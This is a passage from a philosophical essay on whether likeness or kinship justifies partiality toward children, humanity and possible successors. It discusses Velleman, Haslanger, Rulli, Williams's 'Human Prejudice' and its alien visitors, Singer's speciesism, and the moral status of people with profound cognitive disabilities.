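2. This knowledge is much easier to get if I am acquainted with people who are like me in deep-seated ways, and my biological relatives are the people most likely to be.
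3. Knowing oneself in this way is a basic good, because most people rely on it in working out who they are and what they could become.
4. It is wrong to create a child deliberately who will lack a basic good, even if the child will be glad to be alive.
5. So it is wrong to conceive a child with anonymously donated sperm or eggs.

In this argument, the likeness is for the child's benefit. Velleman grants that a child can also be a mirror for its parents, but he denies that they may improve their view of themselves by depriving the child of half of its own. The resemblance can be useful even to someone who doesn't admire it. A man who dislikes his family can learn from them what he is in danger of becoming, whereas someone who never knew his relatives "cannot even turn up his nose at them".

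Haslanger (2009), who writes in *Family, Ancestry and Self* as the adoptive mother of two children, disputes the second and third premises. Against the second, she argues that we learn about ourselves from friends, adoptive relatives and characters in books, and that we must already know something about ourselves to recognise that another person is like us. Against the third, she says she knows many adoptees who lead good lives without ever having met their birth parents. Research that she cites found few differences between adult adoptees and other adults. Most of these, including lower self-esteem, were associated with having searched for birth relatives, and it was unclear whether they were causes or effects of the search. Velleman also believes that knowing his family's history gives meaning to his life. He sees something of his discontent in great-grandparents who emigrated twice, from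 Ukraine to London and then to New York. But he admits that this is imaginative speculation, and Haslanger replies that an adopted child can speculate too. Kornblith (2019), in *Our Sense of Self*, asks how accurate self-conceptions drawn from family history are.

Haslanger's most telling evidence is an anecdote about a friend who remarked that Haslanger looked a lot like her son Isaac. Nobody had said so before, because Isaac is Black and Haslanger is white. People were always telling the friend that her own two sons looked like her, but she couldn't see it. Haslanger concludes that social expectations govern which similarities people notice. If so, people sometimes see a likeness because they already believe in a tie, and then offer the likeness as evidence of how deep the tie goes. The same could easily happen with successors. People who had already decided that some new beings were humanity's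 children would probably see likenesses to us, such as a shared sense of humour.

Rulli assumes that people who want a child have a duty to adopt one who needs a home, unless adopting would mean giving up something that has real value and a central place in their lives. She then asks whether a preference for a genetic child qualifies for this exception.

She thinks physical resemblance is far too trivial to pass. Family resemblance sounds weightier, but she suspects that people value it as a sign of the genetic tie. It is hard to imagine prospective parents choosing an adopted child over a biological one because the adopted child would look more like them. Since resemblance matters because of the tie, it can't explain why the tie matters.

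Likeness of mind has a stronger appeal, because parents might understand a similar child better. Rulli answers with a dilemma. Suppose two musicians long for a musical child and have a daughter with no ear for music. If musicality was central to their hopes, they will be disappointed in her, which a good parent should not be. If they don't much mind, musicality was not central enough to outweigh the needs of a child without parents. Haslanger adds that people with similar temperaments sometimes make terrible families.

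Some parents hope to live on through their descendants. Rulli points out that genes are a poor way to do it, because the average share of a parent's genes that a descendant carries halves with each generation. After ten generations it is below one part in a thousand. Customs, language and values last better, and an adopted child can inherit all of them.

The remaining possibility is that the genetic tie is valuable for its own sake. Rulli considers a suggestion from Niko Kolodny that resembles Brink's argument, with biology in place of psychology. A person's concern for her own future rests partly on a continuous biological process, and a child results from a biological process that began in its parents. Kolodny suggests, very tentatively, that parents may therefore have reason to respond to the child in a way that resembles their concern for themselves. Rulli accepts that this may explain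 some partiality, but says it would be wrong for parents with one biological and one adopted child to favour the biological one. She argues that if the tie doesn't justify favouring one child within a family, it is hardly strong enough to excuse someone from adopting.

Neil Levy and Mianna Lotz, in *Reproductive Cloning and a (Kind of) Genetic Fallacy* (2005), argue that it is a mistake to think the genetic link between parent and child morally valuable, and that the mistake has bad enough consequences that society should fight it rather than pander to it. They conclude that infertile couples' wish for a genetic link is a reason not to offer them cloning. *Cloning and Adoption* (2008) replies that some couples can have defensible reasons for wanting a genetically related child. Rebecca Roache has compared this wish to a preference for associating with one's own race. Di Nucci, in *I love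 my children* (2018), rejects the comparison, mainly because he thinks only the racial preference is discrimination, but he still considers the wish illegitimate because he thinks biology is irrelevant to parental love.

### Four versions of the charge

Someone who calls these attachments narcissistic could be making any of four complaints:

- Motive: what we enjoy in beings like us is really the sight of ourselves.
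- Object: we do not care about such beings for their own sake.
- Arbitrariness: "it is like me" is no reason to care about anything.
- Character: we think too highly of our own traits, and so of anyone who shares them.

The complaint about motive is the most common and the least damaging. A doctor may save a patient because she loves being admired, but that doesn't weaken the patient's claim to be saved. Likewise, someone might champion humanlike successors out of vanity even if there are good reasons to prefer them. Motives still matter as evidence, though. If our main ground for thinking that likeness matters is that so many people feel it does, and that feeling comes from self-admiration, then we should give it little weight, because self-admiration would produce the feeling whether or not likeness mattered.

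The critic also needs to avoid a charge that would apply to every attitude toward successors. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, distinguishes the complaint that people overrate their own good from the much stronger thesis that only our own gratification ever moves us. If the stronger thesis were true, a person who welcomed utterly alien successors would also be gratifying herself, perhaps by feeling broad-minded, and the charge of narcissism would give us no reason to prefer her attitude.

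Whiting's criticism of Brink and Frankfurt concerns the object of love. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every theory of friendship requires friends to care about each other for the other's sake, so failing to do so is serious. Suppose a father who plays the piano forces his daughter through years of lessons she hates. He is putting the resemblance ahead of her good. Another father is delighted that his daughter plays, but would happily drive her to football practice if she gave it up. Both men enjoy the likeness, but only the first deserves the complaint. To know whether it applies to someone, we have to ask what he would do if the likeness conflicted with the other person's good.

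This question is harder to ask about successors, because most of them do not exist yet. Parents can be partial to children they have not yet had, as Douglas (2019) discusses in *Parental Partiality and Future Children*. But before conception there is no particular child to love for its own sake, only a kind of child to hope for, and people choosing among possible successors are in the same position. Velleman's distinction between valuing a type of thing and valuing a particular thing of that type helps answer the worry that they could only be pleasing themselves. His wedding ring is precious to him although it is nothing special as a ring. Likewise, the two musicians can come to love their unmusical daughter completely, and people who had hoped for humanlike successors could give full consideration to whatever successors came.

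The arbitrariness complaint is the most serious. Partialists often answer that the reason to favour successors like oneself is agent-relative and open to everyone, so Martians may favour successors who resemble Martians. This clears the preference of special pleading but doesn't show that it has any basis, since a rule that let everyone favour strangers with the same number of hairs as themselves would be equally fair and would still have no basis.

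In an example from Rulli, a mother who lives in Washington wants her daughter to live "where I live". She might mean Washington, even if she herself later moves to Denver, or she might mean that she wants the two of them to live near each other, wherever that is. The wish for a child "who looks like me" is ambiguous in the same way, and so is the wish for successors who are like us. If we want the match itself, we could get it just as well by altering ourselves to resemble our successors. But hardly anyone who hopes that our successors will love music would be satisfied if they didn't and humans stopped loving it too. Such a person cares about music, and being human is only how she learned what was good in it.

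Mothers have good reason to want their daughters nearby, because they can then have lunch together. Having similar characters can be useful in the same way when the two sides will meet, but it is much less useful between us and successors who will live long after we are dead.

The complaint about character is aimed at people who think a successor's life is good only so far as it contains what humans value. No doubt some of them do overrate human traits, but Adams, in *Self-Love and the Vices of Self-Preference*, argues that arrogance is not essentially an excess of self-love and need not involve it. A woman can be fond of herself and her family while judging both accurately. One test is which human traits a person would be glad to see disappear. Parents often hope that a child will escape their own anxiety or bad temper, and someone who wants our successors to keep our curiosity but lose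 our cruelty evidently doesn't admire everything about humanity. The complaint is probably fair against someone who can't think of any trait to leave out. People can also err in the other direction, and Bernard Williams suspected some of those who would happily see humanity replaced of a kind of self-hatred.

### Varying likeness and relationship separately

To find out whether concern follows likeness or the relationship, we can keep one of them fixed and remove the other.

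Haslanger asks you to imagine placing a newborn with one of two families, the Abbots or the Babbots. They have the same income, values and personalities, and she suggests imagining that the women are twins and so are the men. The only difference is that the Abbots conceived the baby and Ms Abbot carried it. If both pairs of twins are identical, the baby will be as close to the Babbots as to the Abbots, both in resemblance and genetically. Haslanger still finds it plausible that the baby should go to the Abbots if they want it. Likeness can't be the reason, since the baby is equally like both couples. She adds that the reason may be the Abbots' interests rather than the baby's, and that giving the baby to the Babbots isn't wrong if the Abbots don't want it.

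Rulli's case of two couples who leave a hospital with each other's babies supports the same conclusion. Most people think that each couple has the wrong child, even though no one has raised either baby yet. It is hard to believe that anyone would decide against swapping the babies back because each happened to look more like the couple who took it home.

Concern mostly remains when we keep the relationship and remove the likeness. Musical parents owe an unmusical daughter as much as they would owe a musical one. A biological child and an adopted one have equal claims on the parents who are raising them. Friends drift apart in their opinions and remain friends. Aristotle did allow that a man may give up a friend who has become incurably bad, but the friend's badness justifies this, not the lost likeness. If Paul turns cruel and Peter stays kind, each is now equally unlike the other, yet only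 Peter has grounds for leaving.

These examples vary likeness only within a narrow range. The unmusical daughter can still talk, joke and get angry. Two beings probably need something in common before they can be friends, and a person could accept every verdict so far and still think that a successor might be too strange for us to have any relationship with it.

Within that limit, the results bear on the choice between our posthuman descendants and aliens who resemble us. If concern follows the relationship, the posthumans have the better claim to our partiality, though how much better depends on what connects us to them. The swapped babies suggest that descent matters somewhat by itself, but in a family with both biological and adopted children, only the work of bringing them up matters. The strongest tie to the posthumans would then be that each generation had raised and taught the next.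 Rulli's arithmetic about genes is a weaker objection when applied to humanity than to an individual, because one person's genetic share shrinks towards nothing over the generations, while the posthumans' ancestors would all still be human. But humans could also raise and teach the aliens' children, and after enough generations it would be difficult to say why the posthumans should come first.

Biological humans of the far future descend from us, as the posthumans do, and also resemble us. On these results, the resemblance is no reason to be more partial to them. Many people will still feel more warmly towards them, perhaps because they are much easier to picture. Aliens would be strangers whether or not they resembled us, and we would owe the same consideration to those with the same moral status.

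Suppose people had agreed to leave the Earth to the aliens who resemble us, and archaeologists then discovered that the aliens' ancestors had set out from Earth on a forgotten ship. The discovery wouldn't change the aliens' faces, jokes or music, so anyone who cared about them more afterwards would be responding to their lineage.

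## Bernard Williams's visiting aliens and loyalty to humanity

Many people would feel closer to a group of aliens after learning that the aliens' ancestors came from Earth, because they would then think of the aliens as human, or nearly so. Peter Singer thinks being human should make no such difference. In *All Animals Are Equal* (1989), he recalls that when Mary Wollstonecraft argued for the rights of women in 1792, the philosopher Thomas Taylor parodied her in *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, arguing that her reasoning would work equally well for dogs and horses. Singer thinks the basic principle of equality does extend to these animals.

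That principle, which Singer calls the equal consideration of interests, is impartiality towards every creature that has interests. It doesn't require us to treat them all alike, since a pig, for example, would gain nothing from a right to vote. It also doesn't assume that everyone has the same abilities. Singer imagines a society that puts the interests of people with IQs above 100 ahead of everyone else's. Someone who opposes racism only because the races are equally able would have no grounds to object to this. Singer thinks racism is wrong because racists give the interests of their own race more weight than the similar interests of another. People who favour their own species in this way are guilty of speciesism, and Singer thinks most of us are, since we keep animals in cramped, miserable conditions because we enjoy the taste of meat.

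Singer adds that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented, but a stone has no interest in not being kicked along the road. He therefore draws the boundary of moral concern at sentience and argues that drawing it at intelligence would be as arbitrary as drawing it at skin colour. So Singer, like Sidgwick, would count the suffering of any successor in full.

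This argument has a gap, because sentience may determine whose interests can count without showing that they count equally. A speciesist can agree that the mouse's pain matters and still give it less weight than a child's. Singer needs the analogy with racism to close the gap. Shelly Kagan, who had long found the charge of speciesism compelling, argued in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) that Singer had not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice.

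### Important to us

Bernard Williams attacked the analogy in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published posthumously in 2006. He begins with humanity's place in the universe. Petrarch and other Renaissance writers celebrated the excellence of human beings. Luther thought them wretched and fallen, but assumed that their fall was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell dwelt on how small and short-lived we are compared with the stars. Williams thinks they all assumed that humanity ranks somewhere, high or low, on a cosmic scale of importance. He denies that there is any such scale, or any cosmic point of view from which to apply it. In his view, people who feel insignificant under the night sky wrongly treat the absence of a scale as a low rank on one.

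Our lives can still matter from our own point of view. The people who discuss what matters are all human, so Williams finds it unsurprising that being human plays a large part in their values. Someone who puts humans first need only think that humans are more important *to us*, not that they are more important in absolute terms.

Guy Kahane argues in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014) that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss cosmic importance. He thinks how much we matter cosmically depends on how much else of value the universe contains. However small our planet is, we might matter immensely if it has the only intelligent life, but we matter much less if the galaxies are full of such life. This view makes sense if things can have value independently of anyone's point of view, which Williams would not grant. But it does little to support putting humans first. The arrival of visitors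 from another planet would show that we were not alone, and therefore that we mattered less than we might have thought. And a successor species whose lives were as valuable as ours would take over our importance whether or not it resembled us.

### A reason that needs no support

Critics of speciesism have another objection, which does not depend on cosmic importance. They say that "she's one of us" is no more a reason to favour somebody than "he's white" is.

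Williams replies that racists have seldom offered "he's white" as a complete reason. When nobody challenged them, they simply discriminated. When they had to defend themselves, they said that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and kept the system going. By contrast, we openly profess our concern for human beings when we talk of human rights, and "it's a human being" seems to be a complete reason on its own. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like.

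Williams also thinks that further reasons would not help. Humans have language, literature and technology, but it isn't clear why this should entitle us to poison insects, whose variety is as amazing as anything we have produced. He thinks that calling culture simply better than what insects do brings back the universe's scale of importance, while saying that we prize culture only reports another human preference. He puts the same question to philosophers who think that what matters is being a person, roughly a being aware of itself as existing over time. He doesn't see why their esteem for self-awareness should have more authority than most people's esteem for human beings.

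Singer can answer that suffering matters, whoever feels it. Utilitarians sometimes explain this by imagining an ideal observer who takes on all the world's suffering equally. Williams concludes that this would be a nightmare, and that anyone who felt it for a moment and acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu both object that the observer would take in the world's happiness too. Christopher Grau defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) with a scene from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Alyosha tells Ivan that he would not torture one child to death to make all of humanity happy. Grau suggests that a sane and decent observer might likewise find the suffering too much to bear, whatever joys came with it.

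That may be true, but what an observer could bear is a poor guide to what matters. A doctor can judge which patient's pain is worst without feeling any of it, and she would be useless if she felt all of it at once. People can also believe that equal pains matter equally without imagining such an observer. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, raises a related difficulty, which is that if people can judge from a human point of view that humans matter more, they can also judge from it that humans don't. Singer can start from the claim that suffering is bad without supposing that it is bad from the point of view of the universe.

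### The visitors

Williams says the only moral question about animals is how we should treat them, because no animal can ask us to justify ourselves. A white man who thought this was the only question about people of other races would already be prejudiced. So Williams imagines creatures who could ask us to justify ourselves.

The first visitors are kind and want to live closely with us, but their faces crawl with what look like worms. A philosopher might remind us that their kindness matters morally, not their looks. Williams wonders whether that reminder would help if we never got used to them, or if they gently tried to make the rest of the world disgusting too.

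The next visitors look tolerable, are just as kind, and are very reasonable. They have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have, and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humanity divides into collaborators, who Williams expects will include the utilitarians, and resisters, who organise under the slogan "Defend humanity".

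The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams compares to the loyalty of Basque separatists. Loyalty to one's people is an ethical idea whose merits are open to argument, even if "Basque" is not an ethical idea itself. He thinks we already rely on loyalty to our species whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

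The collaborators may hope to settle the dispute with principles that any rational being could accept. Such principles might not tell two very different species how to live together, and the best arrangement could then be to sign a non-aggression pact and stay well apart. If the two did live together, the shared principles might not protect human peculiarities at all.

In the final version, the visitors are still benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. After studying our history, they conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until they get rid of us. We would defend ourselves against ordinary hostile invaders without hesitation. But a person who tries to set aside every human bias has to ask whether self-defence is one more of them. Williams says only that she might agree with the visitors, not that she would have to, or that wise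 visitors would reach this conclusion. If she held back, he says, she could not rule out that she was giving in to a self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question then left is "Which side are you on?"

### Replies to Williams

Singer's 2009 reply, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing us. But if removing us really were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, he says, we should reject the instinct to side with our species as we would any other tribal instinct.

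Singer is right that asking whose side you are on is not an argument, since a member of any gang could ask a doubting friend the same question. But Williams's view of reasons explains why he ends with a question. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motives she already has. A collaborator who feels no loyalty to humanity, and could not reason her way to any, therefore has no reason of loyalty to resist. Williams can ask her to choose a side, but he can't tell her that she has overlooked such a reason.

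Savulescu objects to this view of reasons because it seems to imply that parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau answers that, for Williams, deliberation can draw on emotions, loyalties and imagination, so most uncaring parents could come to care. He also points out that rejecting Williams's view would not refute loyalty to humanity. If some reasons apply to us whatever our motives, a reason for humans to care about humanity might be one of them.

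Savulescu's better objection is that Williams's contrast with racism fails in both directions. A racist could treat "he's white" as a basic reason, without lies about intelligence to support it, and people who favour humans could invent rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is no prejudice. Both points are fair, but a racist who offered no further justification would be just as wrong as one who did, so the lack of a further justification can't be what makes a preference acceptable. Williams has shown that loyalty to humanity is coherent and very common, but not that it belongs with loyalty to one's friends rather than loyalty to one's race.

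His other contrast is more convincing. Animals can't ask us for a justification, while the people whom racists oppressed could and did. But this only helps justify favoring humans over animals. A successor that could ask why it counted for less would be in the same position as those people. We would owe it an answer, and "Because you are not one of us" is the one that racists gave.

Savulescu also imagines that the human beings in the burning building are permanently unconscious. If we knew this, far fewer of us would want to send every available fire engine. He and his co-authors (Pugh and colleagues) conclude that we are moved in the original case because the people inside are persons. Grau responds that many of our practices show a concern for human beings that has nothing to do with their mental powers. One example, from Cora Diamond's *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), is that we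 do not eat our dead. A woman who has died in an accident has no further interest in staying alive or avoiding pain, yet nobody regards her as food. Diamond holds that not being food is part of what we understand a human being to be. She defends the moral importance of being human and also thinks that we undervalue animals.

Jeff McMahan accepts that such practices are hard to justify by a being's own traits alone, but asks whether we should therefore reject that approach or the practices. Diamond's example compares dead humans with dead animals, so even if she is right, it doesn't support ranking humans above aliens whom we could know as colleagues. If a Martian had worked beside us for years and then died, we wouldn't eat her either.

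McMahan, a vegetarian, was Williams's doctoral student for seven years. Whenever he said there were no good arguments for eating meat, he added that Williams must have some. In his reminiscence *Bernard Williams*, he recalls reading *The Human Prejudice* after Williams's death and finding it a profound disappointment. His first criticism is that a special relation can strengthen my reason to benefit someone, but its absence hardly weakens my reason not to harm them. I have more reason to feed my own child than a stranger's, but my reason not to kill a stranger is about as strong as my reason not to kill my child. His second criticism is that relations differ in importance, and Williams never asks how important it is to share a species. McMahan ranks it with sharing a race, at the opposite end of the scale from parenthood.

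The first of these criticisms is sound. A preference for humans might justify rescuing one before an equally deserving alien, but it could not justify tormenting the alien. McMahan offers little argument for the second criticism. Pugh and colleagues give shared membership of humanity slightly more weight because of the history that goes with it, but they too think the reasons it gives us are weak, and that we may act on them only after meeting our stricter duties to persons of other kinds. They add that even Cottingham and Scheffler doubt that reasonable partiality extends to humanity.

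### Resisting removal

McMahan makes his first point about animals, but it applies to the visitors too. Our best objection to their plan is the ordinary right to life, which Scott Alexander invoked against his invading fleet. We can appeal to that right without being loyal to humanity.

Williams doubts that an impartial person could be sure this objection was not self-serving. We can check by reversing the roles. Suppose humans were the wise ones and found a planet of quarrelsome creatures whose neighbours would be better off without them. Most people would think it monstrous to wipe them out, however painlessly, even though we would gain nothing from that verdict. If we would keep a rule against killing the innocent when it protected strangers from us, we are not making an exception for ourselves when it protects us. Utilitarians can't treat such a rule as basic, so for them it does matter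 whether the visitors have calculated the consequences correctly. This is a real problem for utilitarianism, but it doesn't count against being impartial between species.

Savulescu instead suggested that self-interest might make resistance rational even where morality favoured the visitors. Grau objects, with some reason, that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether someone committed to universal principles could *justify* resisting. A right not to be killed does justify it, without appealing to the interests of one species.

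We can't infer from such a right how good the visitors' lives would be, or how much those lives matter. A woman may refuse to give her house to a family who would get more out of it, without thinking that they would be less happy there than she is or that their happiness matters less than hers. In the same way, someone could fight the visitors to the end while admitting that they would make better use of the Earth.

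Suppose that a disease nobody caused is killing everyone, and that the visitors will reach Earth after the last human has died. There would be nobody left with a right to resist them. A dying person who would have resisted them could be glad they were coming without being disloyal. If she thought their lives would be worth less because they were not human, she would need a separate argument, since the case for resistance does not support that view.

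The visitors who want to improve us are a harder case, since they kill nobody. If they altered our minds without our consent, they would still wrong each of us. But they might instead argue so well that, over a few generations, most people freely gave up their old attachments. That would violate nobody's rights, so anyone who objected would have to appeal to loyalty. Williams's essay is most useful here, because he sees that a person can be attached to a particular way of life without thinking it the best one. (G. A. Cohen later defended a similar attachment to humanity as it is.) Such a person would have good reason to mourn, and perhaps to try to win the argument, but not to stop other people from changing their minds.

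### The charge of self-hatred

Williams closes with a warning for people who want to justify every part of humanity's hold on the world before some higher court. He says they are deceiving themselves if they think they have succeeded, and that if they realise they will always fail, they may come to despise themselves, and their self-hatred will be a hatred of humanity. He says there is plenty to loathe about human beings, but their sense of themselves as a species with an ethical identity is not part of it.

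Williams turns the charge of narcissism around, since he suspects that people who would cheerfully see us replaced can't stand themselves. His accusation is no stronger than the original, because it too concerns motive. The visitors could be right even if someone sided with them out of self-disgust.

Pugh and colleagues reply that people who want to improve human nature are not trying to replace it wholesale and need not hate what we are now. That is surely true of someone who would like people to be less cruel. But it doesn't fully answer Williams, who objected to the demand that humanity earn its place by meeting an outside standard, not to every wish for improvement. Parents can want their son to be kinder without thinking he has to deserve his place in the family.

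We can test whether a collaborator hates humanity by asking what she would say about another species with the same record. If she would spare an equally quarrelsome species on another planet but thinks humans should be removed, Williams's diagnosis fits her. Singer would apply his principle to any species, so any fault in his answer isn't self-hatred.

### Who counts as one of us

A resister's slogan about defending humanity leaves open what humanity includes. Savulescu argues that belonging to a species depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and that nobody could think these important in themselves. He imagines that we discover half the people on Earth are made of silicon, not carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he infers that species never mattered to us.

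Grau answers that our everyday idea of a human being is what matters, and that scientific species never did. This idea is older than genetics and has our attitudes to one another built into it. Our silicon neighbours would still be human in this everyday sense. Grau compares Raimond Gaita's remark that the idea of humankind built out of our responses depends little on the scientific criterion.

This is a good reply to the complaint that species boundaries are arbitrary, but it comes at a price. If the silicon people are human although they have a different chemistry, and perhaps no ancestors in common with us, then being human no longer depends on biology or descent. Loyalty to humanity turns into loyalty to those who share a certain kind of life, and other beings might come to share it. (Whether belonging to the species is itself a sort of family tie is a separate matter.)

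The silicon people are like us and have also lived among us, so the example does not show which of these makes us count them as human. We can separate the two by imagining people exactly like them on a distant planet, with whom we have never had any dealings. We would owe them the consideration we owe to any person. But it would be odd for someone to feel that she had to take their side in a war because of the resemblance, whereas she would feel this at once about her silicon neighbours. Shared life appears to explain most of this loyalty, as shared history did among friends.

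On this understanding, a resister's "us" could include aliens. Suppose some of the visitors had settled here generations ago, raised children in our cities and come to argue about justice in our terms. When the managerial fleet arrives, they join the resistance. It would be very strange to tell them that "Defend humanity" was not their slogan because they had the wrong ancestors. They would have a stronger claim on the other resisters' loyalty than a human who collaborated with the fleet.

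It is less clear whether the loyalty Williams describes would extend to descendants who were no longer human. He writes of loyalty to one's *species*, which, taken strictly, would exclude them. But he compares it to defending a culture, and a culture can continue through people who differ greatly from its founders. By that comparison, a loyal human could still regard these descendants as her own people as long as each generation had raised and taught the next, which is also their strongest claim to our partiality.

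The narrowest view is that loyalty extends only to people now alive. That would justify fighting off an attack, but most resisters would want to defend more than the living. Suppose the visitors promised everyone now alive a long and happy life on condition that nobody had any more children, and everyone was willing to accept. Loyalty to other living people would give no one a reason to refuse. Anyone who still thought something was worth defending would be thinking of people who did not yet exist, or of the life they would have carried on.

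## Human beings with profound disabilities and animals of equal ability: species membership as kinship

Loyalty to humanity is easiest to understand when it is owed to people who can talk and make plans. Some people can do neither because of a profound cognitive disability. They share our ancestry, but some animals may be closer to the rest of us in mental capacity than they are. If we still owe them more than we owe those animals, shared ancestry could be the reason.

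Most philosophers who raised this case were really arguing about animals or abortion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, they wanted to know whether self-consciousness or the ability to reason could justify treating people so differently from animals and fetuses. The difference is certainly large. Researchers may perform painful and often lethal experiments on monkeys if the results could help human health. They may not enrol a disabled woman who cannot consent in research that might harm her unless she is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and her legal representative agrees. That holds even if she understands no more of the research than a monkey would. The challenge runs as follows:

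1. A being's moral status depends only on its own mental capacities.
2. Some human beings have mental capacities no greater than those of some animals.
3. So those human beings have the same moral status as those animals.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion must think that we should treat some animals better, some humans worse, or both. *Our Fellow Creatures* (McMahan 2005) defends a version of the first premise that James Rachels also held and called moral individualism. On this view, our basic reasons not to kill or harm an individual come from its own characteristics, not from the groups it belongs to. McMahan wants most of the change to favour animals, but not all of it. Infants with anencephaly are born without cerebral hemispheres and will never be conscious. He argues that if killing such an infant is seriously wrong, killing an animal that cannot be conscious must be too, a consequence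 he finds unacceptable.

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has profound disabilities, doubts the second premise. She sees no reason to assume that any human being has only an animal's capacities. McMahan replies that brains develop gradually, so it would be surprising if development never stopped at a stage comparable to an animal's. He may be right, but we still wouldn't know which people are in that position. Tests can miss abilities that someone cannot put into words, and families and carers often report noticing more the longer they spend with someone who at first seemed unresponsive.

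The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry treats its category of "radical cognitive disability" as a stipulation, and suggests presuming that every actual human being has full moral status, because wrongly denying someone that status would be terrible for her. Treating someone as a partner in conversation also helps her to become one, and our similar bodies make this easier. These are good practical reasons for equal treatment, and they use likeness only as an aid to communication. But many people would want to protect a disabled woman even if a perfect test showed that she had no hidden abilities, and the presumption can't explain why.

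### The human family

Kinship offers an explanation, because on this view a human being's relation to other humans matters whatever her capacities. Robert Nozick sketched one version in his 1983 review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*. He suggested that members of any species may give their fellows more weight than a neutral view would, so lions could put lions first if they were moral agents. This is the weight claim with species in place of likeness, and it gives an agent-relative reason.

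The principle does little more than restate the preference it was meant to support, and someone could propose the same principle for races. Nozick added that we see every human being, however disabled, as part of human history, achievement and family life, while we see animals against a different background. Milburn (2018), in *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan*, notes that Nozick had misgivings about this argument, since a scoundrel could also plead that some differences are too great and complicated to state. Another problem is that after herding a family's sheep for ten years, a dog has a larger part in that family's history than a human stranger does.

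Kittay begins with a closer tie, the one between mother and child. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she argues that each of us is some mother's child, because somebody had to feed, wash and protect us when we could do nothing in return. She insists that her relationship with her daughter Sesha is the same one that other mothers have with their children. If so, society can't honour their relationships while regarding hers as something like keeping a pet. To respect a mother's work, other people must treat her child as someone who deserves it.

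This gives strangers a reason to care about Sesha, but the reason seems to depend on Kittay. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* similarly proposes that some humans who may not be persons deserve equal consideration because of their special relation to persons. The usual objection is that a disabled man whose relatives had died or abandoned him would then have a much weaker claim, when he needs protection most. Kittay can answer that an orphan is still some mother's child, but a calf is some mother's child too. To exclude the calf, she needs a wider tie among human beings, and she asserts one in a passage that Martinič quotes: "As humans, we are indeed a family."

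In *Humanism* (2018), Kieran Setiya draws a stronger conclusion than Nozick. He argues that we have a reason to care about human beings that does not apply to other animals, and that humans, including those born with severe cognitive disabilities, have rights against us that other animals lack. Nozick's principle would only permit us to favour a disabled stranger, whereas on Setiya's view we wrong her if we fail to respect her rights.

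Roger Wertheimer's *Slandering Speciesism* gives the most developed argument for why the species should be the relevant group. He argues that a rule such as "do to others as you would have them do to you" is incomplete until we know which others it covers. A reasoner has to fill the gap with some category she belongs to, and Wertheimer thinks the natural choice is her species, since no other category is as fundamental to explaining what she is. On his account, we have obligations to other humans because we happen to share their nature, not because they all have some admirable property.

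The rule may not need a category as narrow as species. A woman is also an animal, a creature that can suffer and someone who can reason, and the rule could use any of these categories instead. Wertheimer is right that biologists can explain more about her from her species than from her race, but a category that helps explain her body and behaviour may not be the right one for deciding whom she should treat well.

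Wertheimer also points out that most people think being human is enough for equal moral status, but few think it is necessary, a distinction Singer's followers tend to miss. People who watch *Star Wars* readily regard the aliens in the cantina as equals. Wertheimer thinks we would have to recognise the members of another species as our equals if some of them could make agreements with us and claims on us. A successor that could do so would therefore gain no moral status from being human. Kinship would matter only if the successor had lost those abilities, as our descendants conceivably might.

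### McMahan's reply

McMahan answers that sharing a species is too thin a relation to matter in itself. Members of a culture share values, but a person with a radical cognitive disability may have none to share. So all that connects her to every other human is ancestry, genes or the capacity to interbreed, depending on how biologists define a species. McMahan groups sharing a species with sharing a race because both have this sort of biological basis.

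The case of the swapped babies is awkward for McMahan because it suggests that descent matters somewhat even before anyone has raised the child. He has allowed that if biological parenthood matters in itself, sharing a species might too, though only minimally. But most people feel they owe less to a cousin than to a sister, and hardly anything to a fourth cousin. If kinship keeps mattering less as it grows more distant, it will matter very little between strangers whose last common ancestor lived thousands of years ago.

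Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein reply that humanity is more than a biological category. Stephen Mulhall holds that seeing someone as a human being means seeing her as a fellow creature with a place in a common life of language and culture. McMahan objects that some humans take no part in that life, while some animals do. The philosopher George Pitcher, for example, wrote a memoir about two dogs whom he and his partner loved as surrogate children. The dogs knew all his friends and appeared in one of Joyce Carol Oates's novels. A guide dog that leads its owner through a city also contributes more to our common life than an unconscious infant can.

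Mulhall answers that a disabled person cannot share our life because of "the shocks and ills" to which all human beings are exposed. The rest of us might have suffered the same misfortune, whereas a dog isn't unlucky to be a dog. McMahan replies that if sharing the life is what matters, it should make no difference why someone doesn't share it. Mulhall also can't simply say that disabled people get their status from our practice of including them. Within living memory, many societies shut them away in dismal institutions, and we shouldn't conclude that they mattered less then.

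These objections are strong, but using kinship to protect disabled people has a more basic problem. Kinship gives reasons only to kin, while moral status is a claim on everyone. If a disabled woman's claim rested on her kinship with other humans, a Martian would owe her no more than it owed an animal of similar capacities. Its reason to be careful with her would be indirect: her family cares about her, much as other people care about their pets. Most people who think she matters as much as anyone would want to say that a Martian who hurt her wronged *her*.

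Kinship is also a poor justification for what we do to animals. As McMahan objected to Williams, a special relation to some hardly weakens our reasons not to harm others. A father may spend his savings on his disabled son instead of on a sick chimpanzee, but being the boy's father doesn't entitle him to have the chimpanzee infected so that doctors can find a cure. Belonging to the same species could hardly justify more than being a parent does.

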